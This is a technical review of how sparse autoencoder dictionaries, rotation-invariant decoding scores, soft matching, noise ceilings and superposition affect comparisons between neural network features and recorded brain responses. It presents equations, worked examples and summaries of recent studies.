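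A model can be shown a practically unlimited number of stimuli, which offers a way past the separability bound. Thirteen yes-or-no variables make 8,192 conditions, which is too many to test in an animal but feasible in a model. If the points for these conditions were in general position in a layer of 4,096 units, a plane could separate just over half of all groupings. If the code were additive, the points would span only 13 axes, and almost none of the groupings would be separable. With enough conditions, SD can therefore distinguish an orderly code from a random one even without noise.

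Researchers can also add a direction to a model's activity and measure the effect. Wu and colleagues computed a direction for a concept such as Paris by subtracting the model's activity for neutral sentences from its average activity for sentences about the concept. They added this direction to the activity on neutral prompts and measured whether words related to Paris became more likely than words related to Tokyo. They required the Tokyo direction to have the opposite effect and random directions to have none.

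The researchers scaled the push along the concept direction to each model's activity and chose its layer and strength using separate concepts. The effect was significant in all five models, from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, with no clear trend by size. With an earlier, unscaled push, the effect had seemed to grow steadily with model size, but the concept direction's length ranged from 12% to 27% of the activity vector's, so the models did not receive comparable pushes. Forcing a single concept-selective neuron to a high value only degraded the text, whereas pushing along the population direction changed what the text was about.

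Zeng and Wang intervened on the geometry by fine-tuning the models with a loss that made the directions for context, response and outcome more parallel across conditions. The fine-tuning did not include text prediction. The share of inference-present sessions rose from 16.2% to 43.2%. Applying the loss only to the lower layers produced little improvement, while applying it to the higher layers raised accuracy on the first inference trial by about 0.21.

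This is better evidence that the geometry matters than a correlation between sessions. However, computing the loss requires the true context of every training trial to sort the activations into conditions, so the model also learns which trials belong together. The improvement might come from that information rather than from the parallel directions. A useful control would be to train a second model on the same context labels with an ordinary classification loss, with no pressure towards parallel directions, and compare how often the two models make the inference.

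## How can one test the directions themselves?

Rotating the response space leaves decoding accuracy, SD and CCGP exactly as they were, so none of them can show that a particular set of directions is the right one. Let x be a population response, w the weights of a linear decoder, and Q a rotation matrix, for which QᵀQ is the identity. Then

(Qw) · (Qx) = wᵀQᵀQx = w · x

|Qw| = |w|

Every decoder of the original responses has a counterpart that gives the same output for the rotated responses on every trial (first line). The counterpart's weights have the same overall length (second line), so the usual penalty on large weights is the same for both decoders. Training on the rotated data therefore produces the counterpart of the original decoder, with the same held-out accuracy. SD and CCGP are averages of such accuracies, so they don't change.

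One could rotate the activity in Bernardi and colleagues' recordings, replacing each neuron with a weighted mix of all the neurons, and get the same scores, provided that any rescaling of single neurons came first. A good score is therefore evidence about the space and how the conditions are arranged in it, but not evidence that the neurons' own axes or a dictionary's are special.

### What regression leaves open

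Regression from dictionary features to neurons has a similar weakness. Freely fitted weights can undo any invertible blend of the features, so the original and blended features predict neurons equally well.

Regularization, a penalty on the weights, can favour one set of directions over another that fits equally well. Ridge regression penalizes the sum of the squared weights. Blending the features in a way that stretches some directions changes this sum, but rotating them does not. The lasso penalizes the sum of the absolute weights, which does change under rotation. If a neuron's response matches one of two features, its weights are (1, 0). After a 45° rotation of the features, they become (0.71, 0.71). The squares still add up to 1, but the absolute values now add up to 1.41, so the lasso favours the original features.

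Unlike a rotation of the raw units, a sparse autoencoder's code has more entries than the layer has units, and each entry passes through a rectifier. Changing the directions changes the resulting nonlinear functions of the activity, so even an unrestricted regression can give a different score. But a wide set of random directions with rectifiers also provides nonlinear functions that the raw units lack. If a dictionary predicts neurons better than the raw units do, the reason may be these extra functions and not what the dictionary learned.

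### Matching features to neurons

A stricter approach forbids blending and pairs individual features with individual neurons. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, developed a score of this kind. For two systems of equal size, it is the average correlation between units under the best one-to-one pairing. For systems of different sizes, each unit can divide its match among several partners:

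s = max over P of Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ (xᵢ · yⱼ)

Here xᵢ holds the responses of unit i in one system to all the stimuli, and yⱼ does the same for unit j in the other. Each is centred and scaled to length 1, so their dot product is a correlation. The entries of P can't be negative, and with Nₓ units in one system and N_y in the other, each row must add up to 1/Nₓ and each column to 1/N_y. Every unit within a system therefore gets an equal share of the matching.

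The equal shares prevent a large system from matching everything. Khosla and Williams give an example with two small networks, X and Y, that have nothing in common, and a larger network Z that contains the units of both. If each unit takes its best partner, X and Y both match Z perfectly. Soft matching scores each at 50% with Z.

To test whether axes matter in image networks, Khosla and Williams rotated one network's responses step by step towards a random basis and recomputed its match score with a second network. When the two networks had been trained from different random starting weights, the score fell gradually with the rotation, in both early and late layers. It also fell when the networks had different architectures or training images. The networks had therefore learned partly similar single-unit responses, which a score that ignores rotation could not have detected.

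Khosla and Williams also compared four image networks with human brain imaging. Linear regression ranked the networks much the same in three visual pathways, while soft matching ranked convolutional networks above transformers in the pathway associated with object recognition. They point out that this agrees with what researchers expect of these systems, but such agreement is weak validation for a new measure. The imaging also pools many neurons at each point, so the test provides little evidence about single-neuron tuning.

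Equal shares make the soft matching score misleadingly low when a dictionary is much larger than the recording. Suppose each of 200 neurons has an exact match among 16,384 features and the other features are unrelated to the neurons. The score is then only 200/16,384, or about 0.01. It is better in this case to match each neuron to a different feature and leave the remaining features unmatched. Larger dictionaries then have an advantage again, so the dictionaries being compared must be the same size. Superposition can also lower matching scores, because a neuron that mixes several features doesn't closely resemble any of them.

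### Predicting a neuron from a few features

A less rigid test lets the regression combine only k features. Suppose a neuron's response matches one of 1,000 uncorrelated features with equal variance. The table shows the best correlation that k features can typically reach without noise, before and after randomly rotating the features.

| Features allowed (k) | Original features | Rotated features |
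|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 |

With all 1,000 features, the two sets are indistinguishable. The directions matter most when k is small, so the researcher should report the whole curve.

In *Modeling Visual Cortex by Maximizing Layer-wise Multiscale Manifold Capacity* (November 2026), Yerxa, Chung and Simoncelli applied this kind of regression to macaque visual cortex. They used recordings from 102 V1 neurons and 103 V2 neurons responding to 450 images of textures and matched noise, and from 211 V4 neurons responding to 480 natural and partly scrambled images. The models were versions of AlexNet, an early image-recognition network. One had learned to label images, one had also learned to resist small image distortions, and one had random weights. In the researchers' own version, each stage learned separately from simulated video.

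For each neuron, they used the lasso on the training images to select about k model units, with k ranging from 5 to 1,000. Because the lasso shrinks the weights it keeps, they then refitted those weights with ridge regression. They tested the predictions on held-out images and scored them by the median correlation across neurons, averaged over the splits.

The trained networks generally differed most clearly from the random one when k, the number of units the regression could use, was small. In V1, the random network began to catch up with the label-trained network only when the regression could use hundreds of units. In V2, the few most predictive units accounted for most of the difference between models, and additional units helped all the models about equally. Yerxa and colleagues conclude that limiting the number of units can reveal effects of training that a large regression hides.

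This is good evidence that training concentrates useful information in fewer units. But the candidates were the networks' raw units, not dictionary features, and they weren't compared with rotated copies of the same networks. The method would work equally well with a dictionary. In the strictest version, where k = 1, the researcher uses the training stimuli to choose one feature and its weight for a neuron, then predicts the neuron's responses to new stimuli without refitting.

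### Splits and noise ceilings

A fair test needs at least two kinds of split, one that holds out individual stimuli and one that holds out whole conditions. The textures in the V1 and V2 recordings came from 15 photographs of materials such as tree bark. Holding out some of the bark images tests new stimuli, but testing a new condition requires holding out all of them. The dictionary's training data should also exclude the test stimuli.

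The researcher must choose the layer, the features and the penalty without looking at the test scores. Yerxa and colleagues used regressions on all units in their main comparison and reported each model's highest-scoring layer, which favours models with more layers.

Even a perfect model can't predict the noise in a neuron's responses. If the researcher averages n repeats of each stimulus, the highest correlation that any model can expect is the noise ceiling:

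r_max = √[σ_s² / (σ_s² + σ_n²/n)]

Here σ_s² is the variance of the neuron's true average response across stimuli, and σ_n² is the variance of its noise from one repeat to the next. In *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks*, Cadena, Willeke and colleagues (2024) estimated that the stimulus accounts for an average of about 31% of the variance in single responses for V1 neurons and 32% for V4 neurons, excluding neurons below 15%. For an average V1 neuron, the ceiling is 0.55 with one repeat and 0.90 with ten, so a measured correlation of 0.5 would be close to the ceiling with one repeat but well below it with ten.

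The true variances are unknown, so researchers estimate the ceiling from the repeats. One method, which *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* takes from Schoppe and colleagues (2016), *Measuring the Performance of Neural Models*, is

σ_s² ≈ [n · Var(average response) − average Var(single response)] / (n − 1)

Both variances are taken across stimuli. Dividing the model's correlation by r_max gives a score where 1 is perfect. Another way to estimate r_max is to split the repeats into halves and correlate their averages. If that correlation is r, the reliability of the full average is about 2r/(1 + r), and r_max is the square root of the reliability. For example, when the halves correlate at 0.6, the reliability is 0.75 and r_max is 0.87.

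Both methods assume that noise is independent across repeats and has constant variance, as *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) explains. Slow drift in a neuron's firing violates this. Pospisil and Bair (2021), in *The unbiased estimation of the fraction of variance explained by a model*, found that some existing corrections substantially overestimate how well models fit, so the uncorrected score belongs in the report as well. Yerxa and colleagues' scores are uncorrected correlations, which can rank models on the same neurons but don't show how close any model comes to the noise ceiling.

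### Which rivals a dictionary has to beat

The rival feature sets should go through the same selection procedure, with the same k and the same splits.

| Rival | What a tie would suggest |
|---|---|
| Raw units of the same layer | The network's own axes predict neurons equally well |
| Principal components | The directions of greatest variance are enough |
| Random directions with rectifiers, equal in number and sparsity | The expansion explains the score |
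| Equal-sized dictionary learned from an untrained copy of the network | The architecture and the stimuli explain the score |
| Random rotation of the dictionary's code | The space matters, but not these directions |

*Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) used a version of the random-direction control. It compared trained sparse autoencoders with randomly initialized ones of the same design to check whether extra dimensions and sparsity alone improved the match between networks.

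Comparisons need to control for dictionary size because searching more candidates turns up better accidental matches. With 400 training images, the best of 512 unrelated features typically has a correlation of about 0.16 with a neuron, and the best of 16,384 about 0.21. Testing on held-out images exposes these accidental matches, but a larger dictionary also contains more features that happen to come close to a neuron's real tuning, and those still match on held-out images.

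### A model's own activations

Dictionary papers often report how well a sparse autoencoder reconstructs a model's activations on held-out text or images. This is much easier than predicting a recorded neuron, because the autoencoder computes its code from the same activations it has to rebuild. A high score shows that the dictionary compresses new activations well, but it doesn't single out the dictionary's directions, since the full set of principal components reconstructs every activation perfectly.

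With recorded neurons, the features come from a model and the responses from an animal's cortex, and the dictionary isn't trained to match the two. Success is therefore more surprising, but failure is harder to interpret. The dictionary may describe the model incorrectly, or it may describe the model correctly while the cortex uses different features. Noise in the neural responses also lowers the maximum possible score, which is 1 for a model that always gives the same response to the same input.

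Within a model, a better test of a direction is to change the activation along it and predict what happens. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) did this with image models in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*. They computed a sparse code for each image patch, changed one entry, rebuilt the activation, added back the part the dictionary had failed to reconstruct, and passed the result to the rest of the system. Changing features for bird markings altered the predicted species, and suppressing a "sand" or "grass" feature removed that label from a scene while preserving the others. Changes of equal size along random directions, like those Wu and colleagues used, would show whether such effects are specific to the learned direction.

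### Probes on dictionary codes

If dictionary entries correspond to a model's concepts, a probe trained on a few entries should need less data and generalize better than one trained on raw activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this prediction on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mainly with the language model Gemma-2-9B. For each task, the researchers trained a probe on the 16 or 128 entries whose average activity differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples.

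They then tested whether adding dictionary probes to a set of five ordinary methods, including logistic regression, would improve results. For each task, they picked the method with the best validation score and measured its performance on test data. With plenty of balanced data, a dictionary probe was picked in 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding the probes slightly lowered the average test score. The probes brought no meaningful improvement when training examples were scarce or one answer was rare, and they did no better than logistic regression when some labels were wrong.

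The researchers also trained probes on eight tasks and tested them on altered examples, such as text in another language or cartoon characters in place of historical figures. This test resembles holding out conditions, and plain logistic regression did better here too. Irrelevant entries explain part of the failure. In a task that involved spotting the phrase "living room", keeping only the most relevant of eight entries raised the score by only 0.024, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect result gives 1.

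Losing to a probe doesn't prove that a dictionary's directions are wrong, because the probe is trained on labels and the dictionary isn't. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) provides a sharper test because it uses artificial activations with known features. It measures F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real cases detected. Logistic regression on the activations reached 0.974 for the 4,096 most frequent features, while the best sparse autoencoder reached about 0.88. Since a linear decoder could recover almost all of the information, the shortfall came from the autoencoder.

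*Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026), a study of a model that predicts protein structure, shows the difference between testing a space and testing directions. In the main part of the network, a probe on all the dictionary entries together reached about 97% of the F1 of a probe on raw activations. The best single entry for helices, a common protein shape, scored 0.73 against the probe's 0.85, and the best for strands scored 0.51 against 0.82. The dictionary had preserved the information, but no single entry isolated either concept as well as the probe did.

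### Different dictionaries from the same activations

A test of directions also assumes that training would find the same directions again. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of dictionaries that differed only in the random seed for their initial weights. They used an algorithm to pair each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other to maximize the average similarity, once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

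In a small model, Pythia 160M, 42% of about 32,000 features were shared between dictionaries. In Llama 3 8B, 30% of about 131,000 features were shared. Even among nine dictionaries trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others. Some of these unshared features had clear meanings, so an interpretable feature won't necessarily reappear in another dictionary.

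The overlap depends heavily on the dictionary's design. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with the penalty on absolute activity than with a fixed number of active entries, and earlier work had found over 90% overlap between smaller dictionaries trained with that penalty. Longer training also increased the overlap. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of features were stable with 64 active entries per input, 56% with 128, and almost none with 256. Six statistics from a single training run predicted fairly well which features would be stable, so a researcher could screen features without training many dictionaries.

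*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) found that stable features carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict the model's output. The unstable features cluster in subspaces that reappear across training runs, even though the individual features don't. This is the rotation problem in practice, since each training run appears to produce different axes for the same region of activation space. A study that matches features to neurons should therefore repeat the entire test with several seeds and report the stable features separately.

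Changing the dictionary's size also raises the question of what counts as one feature. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of features canonical if it is unique and complete and its features can't be divided further. When they added features from larger dictionaries to smaller ones trained on the same model, some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionaries had been incomplete. They also trained a second autoencoder on the directions learned by the first, and it split an "Einstein" feature into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

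They explain the mixing with an example of three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six features needs two active entries to describe a blue square, while a dictionary of nine combinations needs only one, so the sparsity penalty favours the combinations. Neuroscientists would say a "blue square" feature has nonlinear mixed selectivity. The size of the dictionary can therefore determine whether a neuron appears to match one variable or a combination.

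### When a dictionary is unique

*Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (2025) treats instability as a problem to solve and points to mathematical conditions under which only one dictionary fits the data. One condition uses the dictionary's spark, which is the smallest number of its directions that can add up to zero when each is given a nonzero weight. If at most k features are active at a time and the spark is greater than 2k, no two sparse codes can produce the same activity. If two did, subtracting one from the other would leave a weighted sum of at most 2k directions equal to zero, which a spark above 2k rules out. The three directions at 120° from the earlier example have a spark of 3, which guarantees a unique code when one feature is active but not when two are.

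This condition makes the code unique for a given dictionary. The dictionary itself is unique only if the features also occur in sufficiently varied combinations. Computing the spark of a large dictionary is impractical, as *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) notes, so researchers use approximate conditions. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) says that nobody knows whether trained dictionaries meet such conditions, and that the simple encoder in most sparse autoencoders may be too weak to find the unique code even if the dictionary meets them.

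Peng, Kleinberg and Garg proved a broader uniqueness result in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (October 2026). They assume that every activation is exactly a sum of at most K features with non-negative strengths, and that no combination of up to 2K directions comes close to cancelling. They also assume that every set of K features occurs together in the data with freely varying strengths. They then consider other dictionaries that describe the activations exactly and also avoid such cancellation. No other dictionary of the same size as the true one can describe every activation using at most K features. No dictionary of any size can always use fewer than K, and any dictionary smaller than the true one must sometimes use at least 2K.

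Leask and colleagues' coloured shapes don't meet the richness condition. An object is never both red and blue, and if features are either on or off, the strengths of "blue" and "square" never vary separately. The two papers are therefore compatible, but it remains unclear how often real features behave like those of the coloured shapes.

Peng and colleagues also proved that a dictionary too small to hold every feature can still recover the most common ones, if it uses the right sparsity and the data are varied enough. The guarantee is weak, because if the frequency of the nth most common feature falls as 1/n², making the dictionary 16 times larger guarantees only about four times as many correct features.

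Their experiments gave much better results than the guarantee. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary, again with a cosine of at least 0.7. This is compatible with Paulo and Belrose's 30%, which comes from comparing two large dictionaries from another kind of model and includes many rare features.

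Reproducibility alone can't show that directions are correct, because principal component analysis always returns the same axes from the same data. Peng and colleagues therefore also trained dictionaries on different collections of text. Between 26% and 59% of the directions matched across collections, while at most 15% of the principal components did, with a median of 1%. This is better evidence that the sparse directions belong to the model and not to the sample of text. However, Peng and colleagues have not yet tested the prediction on the internal layers of models that generate text.

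## Can two systems share features and still score as different?

Researchers often compare two networks, or a network and a brain area, by calculating a similarity score from raw unit responses. The score depends both on which features the systems share and on how each system maps its features onto units. Under superposition, two systems with identical features can therefore score as almost unrelated.

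### Four features in two units

Suppose two systems each use two units to code the same four features. The features are never negative, and all four are equally common and equally strong.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| System A | f₁ − f₂ | f₃ − f₄ |
| System B | f₁ − f₃ | f₂ − f₄ |

If only one feature is active at a time, rectifiers recover all four features from either system. In system A, for example, a positive response in unit 1 gives the value of f₁, and a negative response gives the value of f₂. But each unit in A correlates at only 0.5 with its best partner in B, and a linear regression on both of A's units explains only half the variance of each unit in B.

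### How the packing enters the score

Two common scores compare responses to pairs of stimuli. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures how similar a system's responses are for every pair of stimuli, then correlates these similarities with the other system's. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) subtracts each unit's mean response, computes the dot product between the responses to every pair of stimuli, and takes the cosine between the two systems' tables of dot products. The two scores usually differ, but *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* (Williams, 2025) showed that they become equivalent if RSA also includes a centring step.

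A 2026 study of alignment scores derived what both of them measure under superposition. Let z be the vector of n feature values for a stimulus, which is the same in both systems. Each system has m units and its own packing matrix A, whose columns are the feature directions:

y = Az

The dot product between a system's responses to stimuli s and t is then

y(s) · y(t) = z(s)ᵀAᵀA z(t) = z(s)ᵀG z(t)

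G = AᵀA is the Gram matrix of the packing. Its diagonal entries are the squared lengths of the feature directions, and the other entries are the overlaps between directions.

To compare systems a and b, both scores multiply the two systems' dot products for the same pair of stimuli and average over many pairs. If the features have mean zero, equal variance and no correlation with one another, the product of two different features averages to zero. Only products of matching entries in the two Gram matrices remain:

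score ≈ Σᵢⱼ Gᵃᵢⱼ Gᵇᵢⱼ / √[Σᵢⱼ (Gᵃᵢⱼ)² × Σᵢⱼ (Gᵇᵢⱼ)²]

The score no longer depends on the feature values, so it compares only the two packings. In the four-feature example, each Gram matrix has four 1s on the diagonal and four −1s off it. The −1s are in different places in the two matrices, so only the diagonals overlap, and the score is 4/8 = 0.5.

### A thousand features in a hundred units

Now suppose each system packs the same 1,000 features into 100 units, with every entry of A drawn independently from a normal distribution. The diagonal entries of each Gram matrix are close to 100, and their squares add up to about 10 million. The overlaps are typically only about 10 in size, but there are 999,000 of them, and their squares add up to about 100 million. The diagonals agree between the two systems, while the overlaps are unrelated. The expected score is therefore about

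m / (m + n + 1) = 100 / 1,101 ≈ 0.09

Linear regression has a similar problem. The 100 units of one system capture only 100 of the 1,000 dimensions in which the features vary, so they explain about a tenth of the variance in the other system's units.

| Units in each system | RSA or CKA | Variance explained by regression |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 300 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 1 |
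| 10,000 | 0.91 | 1 |

With 1,000 units, superposition is unnecessary, but random directions still overlap, so RSA and CKA reach only 0.5. A low score is therefore not evidence of superposition either.

One-to-one matching of units also depends on how each system packs features into units. Longon and colleagues give the example of a unit that mixes three uncorrelated features equally. Its correlation with a unit that codes just one of them is 1/√3, or about 0.58. For a mixture of n features, the correlation is 1/√n. The soft-matching score described earlier reaches 1 only if both systems pack the features in the same way, apart from the order of the units.

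The figure of 0.09 depends heavily on the assumption that all features have equal variance. If features are correlated or have unequal variances, the expected score is m / (m + 1 + PR), where PR is the participation ratio of the feature values. If the variances of 1,000 features fall as 1/n, PR is about 34 and the expected score rises to about 0.74. A few strong features that both systems share can therefore hide most of the effect of packing.

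These strong features may only reflect broad categories. *Dogs aren't Cars*, a study of image networks, found that when the stimuli span many categories, agreement about categories dominates CKA, even if the networks disagree about individual images. The lowest-capacity networks in its comparison were the most closely aligned. CKA can therefore underestimate shared features in one experiment and overestimate them in another.

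### When systems that share less score higher

Packing would be a smaller problem if it lowered every score by the same amount, because the ranking of systems would still be correct. But the loss depends on the number of units. Suppose system A packs 1,000 features into 450 units, and we compare it with two partners:

| Partner | Units | Features shared with A | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
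| B | 150 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 0.20 |
| C | 450 | 700 of 1,000 | 0.22 |

C scores higher even though it lacks 300 of A's features. The alignment study found such reversals in simulations where two systems shared 70% to 100% of their features and one had fewer units.

The reversal also depends on the features having equal variance. If the variances fall as 1/n and C shares 70% of the features at every level of strength, the expected scores are about 0.87 for B and 0.65 for C, which ranks them correctly. Nobody knows the variances of the true features in a real network or brain area, so it is hard to say how often packing reverses a published ranking.

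Differences in packing might also explain why larger models tend to score as more similar to one another, since the alignment study suggests that larger models compress their features less. However, the similarity trend is disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, examined a correction that calibrates the best CKA score across layers against randomly paired inputs. For one family of language models, the correction turned a positive trend with size (0.68) into a negative one (−0.85). They attribute the drop largely to how the correction handles the maximum over layers.

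### When sparse recovery can undo the packing

A low score doesn't mean that the features are lost. Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, shows that m units can be enough for n features if only k are active at a time and

m ≥ C · k · ln(n/k)

where C is a constant that depends on the packing and the recovery method. The alignment study uses C = 1 as a benchmark, but notes that the true threshold may differ. With 16 of 1,000 features active, the benchmark is 66 units. The 100-unit systems above could therefore retain every feature value and still have a score of 0.09.

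Two systems can share features and still score as different because two random stimuli with 16 active features each share only about 0.26 features on average. The true similarity is close to zero for most pairs, so much of the variation in a system's pairwise similarities comes from accidental overlaps between feature directions. RSA and CKA include this interference in their scores, while a sparse decoder can remove it by searching for the few features that could have produced the response.

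Longon and colleagues prove that exact recovery in both systems brings the matching score up to 1. They assume both packings have the restricted isometry property, meaning that packing barely changes the length of any sufficiently sparse feature vector. Two different stimuli therefore can't produce the same response.

The decoder also has to be nonlinear to take full advantage of sparsity. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) derives the gap between linear and nonlinear decoding. Shi and colleagues summarize the result in their survey of superposition: for a single linear decoder to work for every combination of k active features, the number of units must grow almost as fast as k², while for a sparse solver it must grow roughly in proportion to k.

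The guarantee also requires the features to mix linearly (y = Az). Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, proved that training a network to classify its inputs can produce this linear mixing. If the network has at least as many units as there are independent feature combinations that determine the labels, the part of its best code that affects classification is linear in the features. With fewer units, the best code is generally nonlinear. In simulations with eight such combinations, a nonlinear encoder outperformed a linear one with two, four or six units and matched it with eight or ten. Severe compression may therefore break the linear mixing that recovery requires.

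Recovery is harder when the packing is unknown, as it is in any real network. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves full recovery only when almost all features are inactive and the directions don't overlap positively. In Zhou and Klindt's simulations, a sparse solver trained with the true feature values recovered them almost perfectly. Dictionary learning without those values reached an average correlation of about 0.86 with the true features when one was active at a time, but did notably worse when more were active.

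Correlated features can still be recovered when the packing is known, but correlations can cause a dictionary to learn the wrong features. In a toy model with 50 correlated features, *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) found that a sparse autoencoder learned the true features when its number of active entries matched the true number, 11. With too few active entries, it mixed features that tended to occur together. The true number is not known for a real network, so it can't be used to set the number of active entries.

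### Tests with known features

The alignment study tested its argument on artificial systems with 1,024 features, of which 32 or 64 were active at a time. It first trained SAEs with access to the true feature values. When the number of units exceeded the benchmark, regression between the two systems' recovered codes scored close to 1, while the score for raw units fell as compression increased.

The researchers then trained SAEs on the responses alone. Regression between the SAE codes scored well above regression between raw units and close to the first result. Below the benchmark, all the scores got worse. The SAEs had an advantage because their codes had exactly as many entries as there were true features, and the correct number of active ones.

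Longon and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to compress and reconstruct 64 features, each active 10% of the time. The two networks in a pair started from different random weights, and each learned its own packing. Almost every unit's packing weights had a correlation below 0.5 with those of its best match in the other network, so the two networks had packed the same features differently. They then trained an SAE with 64 entries on each network and compared soft matching scores on held-out data.

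With 16 or 32 units, the SAE codes matched much better than the raw units, and at 32 units their score approached 1. With eight units, they scored lower than the raw units. Longon and colleagues suspect that the two eight-unit networks had stored different features. The SAEs may also have failed to recover the features, since the benchmark for recovering 64 features with 6.4 active on average is about 15 units. These explanations are hard to separate because a network that stores fewer features also needs fewer units for them to be recoverable.

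Both studies used TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of active entries for every input. The choice of autoencoder design can affect how many features are recovered. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) packed 3,200 random feature directions into 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active. When all features were equally common, the TopK design recovered 99.9% of the directions, while three other designs recovered almost none despite explaining about 67% of the variance. With a more realistic mix of common and rare features, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7% to 9%, mostly the common ones. TopK's success with equally common features may therefore not carry over to trained networks.

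### Tests between trained networks

Longon and colleagues next compared pairs of image networks that differed only in their random starting weights. They used two architectures, ResNet50 and a vision transformer, and took activations from a middle and a late layer of each. They trained the SAEs on one set of photographs and computed soft matching scores on 50,000 others.

| Network | Middle layer | Late layer |
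|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | SAE codes scored lower than raw units | SAE codes scored higher |
| Vision transformer | SAE codes scored higher | SAE codes scored higher, by a larger margin |

They suggest that late layers code more complex and sparser features, which makes superposition more likely, while the middle layer of ResNet50 may have little superposition to undo. This explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the results. It allows a higher score to count as evidence of superposition and a lower one as evidence of its absence, so testing it requires an independent measure of superposition in each layer.

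In linear regression, only the predicting network needs an SAE, because the regression weights can recombine the recovered features to match how the other network mixes features in its units. SAE codes generally predicted raw units better than raw units did, and Longon and colleagues applied the same method to human brain imaging. But except in the 32-unit toy networks, predicting SAE codes from other SAE codes gave lower scores than predicting raw units from raw units. They attribute this to the combined errors of two imperfect SAEs and the extra dimensions that the regression has to predict.

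That result conflicts with the alignment study's result on artificial systems, where regression between two SAE codes scored well above regression between raw units. The likely reason is that every artificial system contained every feature and each SAE had the right settings, neither of which holds for trained networks.

The alignment study also compared layers of two pretrained image models, DINO and CLIP. In most layer pairs, one model's SAE code predicted the other model's raw activations on 10,000 held-out images better than the first model's raw activations did. However, the researchers trained the two SAEs together with a shared code, using a loss that required each model's code to reconstruct both models' activations. The code therefore came from a nonlinear encoder already trained to predict the target, while the prediction from raw activations used only linear regression. The improvement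 may reflect this more flexible predictor rather than the removal of superposition.

*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) notes that tying dictionaries together avoids having to match their entries. But a cleaner test of superposition would be to train each SAE on its own model, or to give the raw activations an equally flexible nonlinear predictor without a sparse code.

Zhou and Klindt found indirect support for the packing argument without using dictionaries. In all twelve directed comparisons among four image networks, units with more interpretable responses tended to have closer matches in the other network. When they compared inferotemporal cortex, an area involved in object recognition, between two monkeys, the correlations were also positive but weak (0.16 and 0.14), and neither was significant. This pattern would be expected if mixed units are hard to match because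 each network mixes features differently. It could also arise if some features are both easier to interpret and more likely to appear in every network.

### What else could raise the score?

As discussed earlier, an SAE's extra dimensions, sparsity and nonlinearity might raise a similarity score even if the original units weren't in superposition.

If a trained SAE scores higher than Longon and colleagues' control, an SAE with random weights, these changes can't fully explain the improvement. The control is a strong baseline in regression. Shi and colleagues describe a proof that suitable random one-layer networks make every "A and B" combination of on-off features linearly readable, with an error that shrinks as the network gets wider.

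The control is less demanding in the soft matching test, where Longon and colleagues matched a random code from one network with a trained code from the other. Individual random directions are unlikely to resemble learned ones, so a low score for the random code is unsurprising.

Even a result clearly better than with random weights does not show what the trained SAE has learned. Suppose two networks code "blue" and "square" separately, and the training images include many blue squares. Sparsity can favour a single "blue square" entry in each dictionary, as in Leask and colleagues' example. The two entries would match well, although neither network had a feature for the combination. Longon and colleagues acknowledge that their SAEs may have created new representations this way.

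A stricter control would randomize only part of the SAE. Korznikov and colleagues trained some SAEs with either the encoder or the decoder directions fixed at random values, and others whose directions had to stay close to a random starting point. On language-model activations, these constrained SAEs scored close to fully trained ones in automated interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and in probes on a few entries (0.69 against 0.72). The mildest constraint lets each direction turn by up to 37°, so those directions are not entirely random. If SAEs with fully fixed random directions raised similarity between networks as much as trained ones, the learned directions would not be responsible for the increase.

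The untrained-network baseline described earlier would also help here. Researchers could also build artificial systems that share 70%, 85% or 100% of their features and check whether scores computed from the SAE codes rank them correctly. An SAE that raises every score equally would fail this test.

SAEs can also introduce a mismatch of their own by dividing the same variable in different ways. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) examined continuous variables such as hue, which SAEs divide among several entries that each cover part of the range. Individual directions did not clearly correspond across SAEs, but the SAEs' codes agreed strongly when compared only at points along one such variable. If one dictionary has an entry centred on red and another has entries on either side of it, matching entries one by one gives a low score even though both dictionaries describe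 the same hues. Comparing groups of entries would avoid this low score, but it would test the space that a group spans rather than the individual directions.

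## Do dictionary features predict recorded brain responses?

Dictionary features learned from artificial networks predict human brain responses to new images and sentences, usually about as well as the raw activations they came from. Nearly all the evidence comes from functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. No published experiment appears to test the features of a model's sparse autoencoder (SAE) against held-out responses of single neurons in monkey or mouse cortex.

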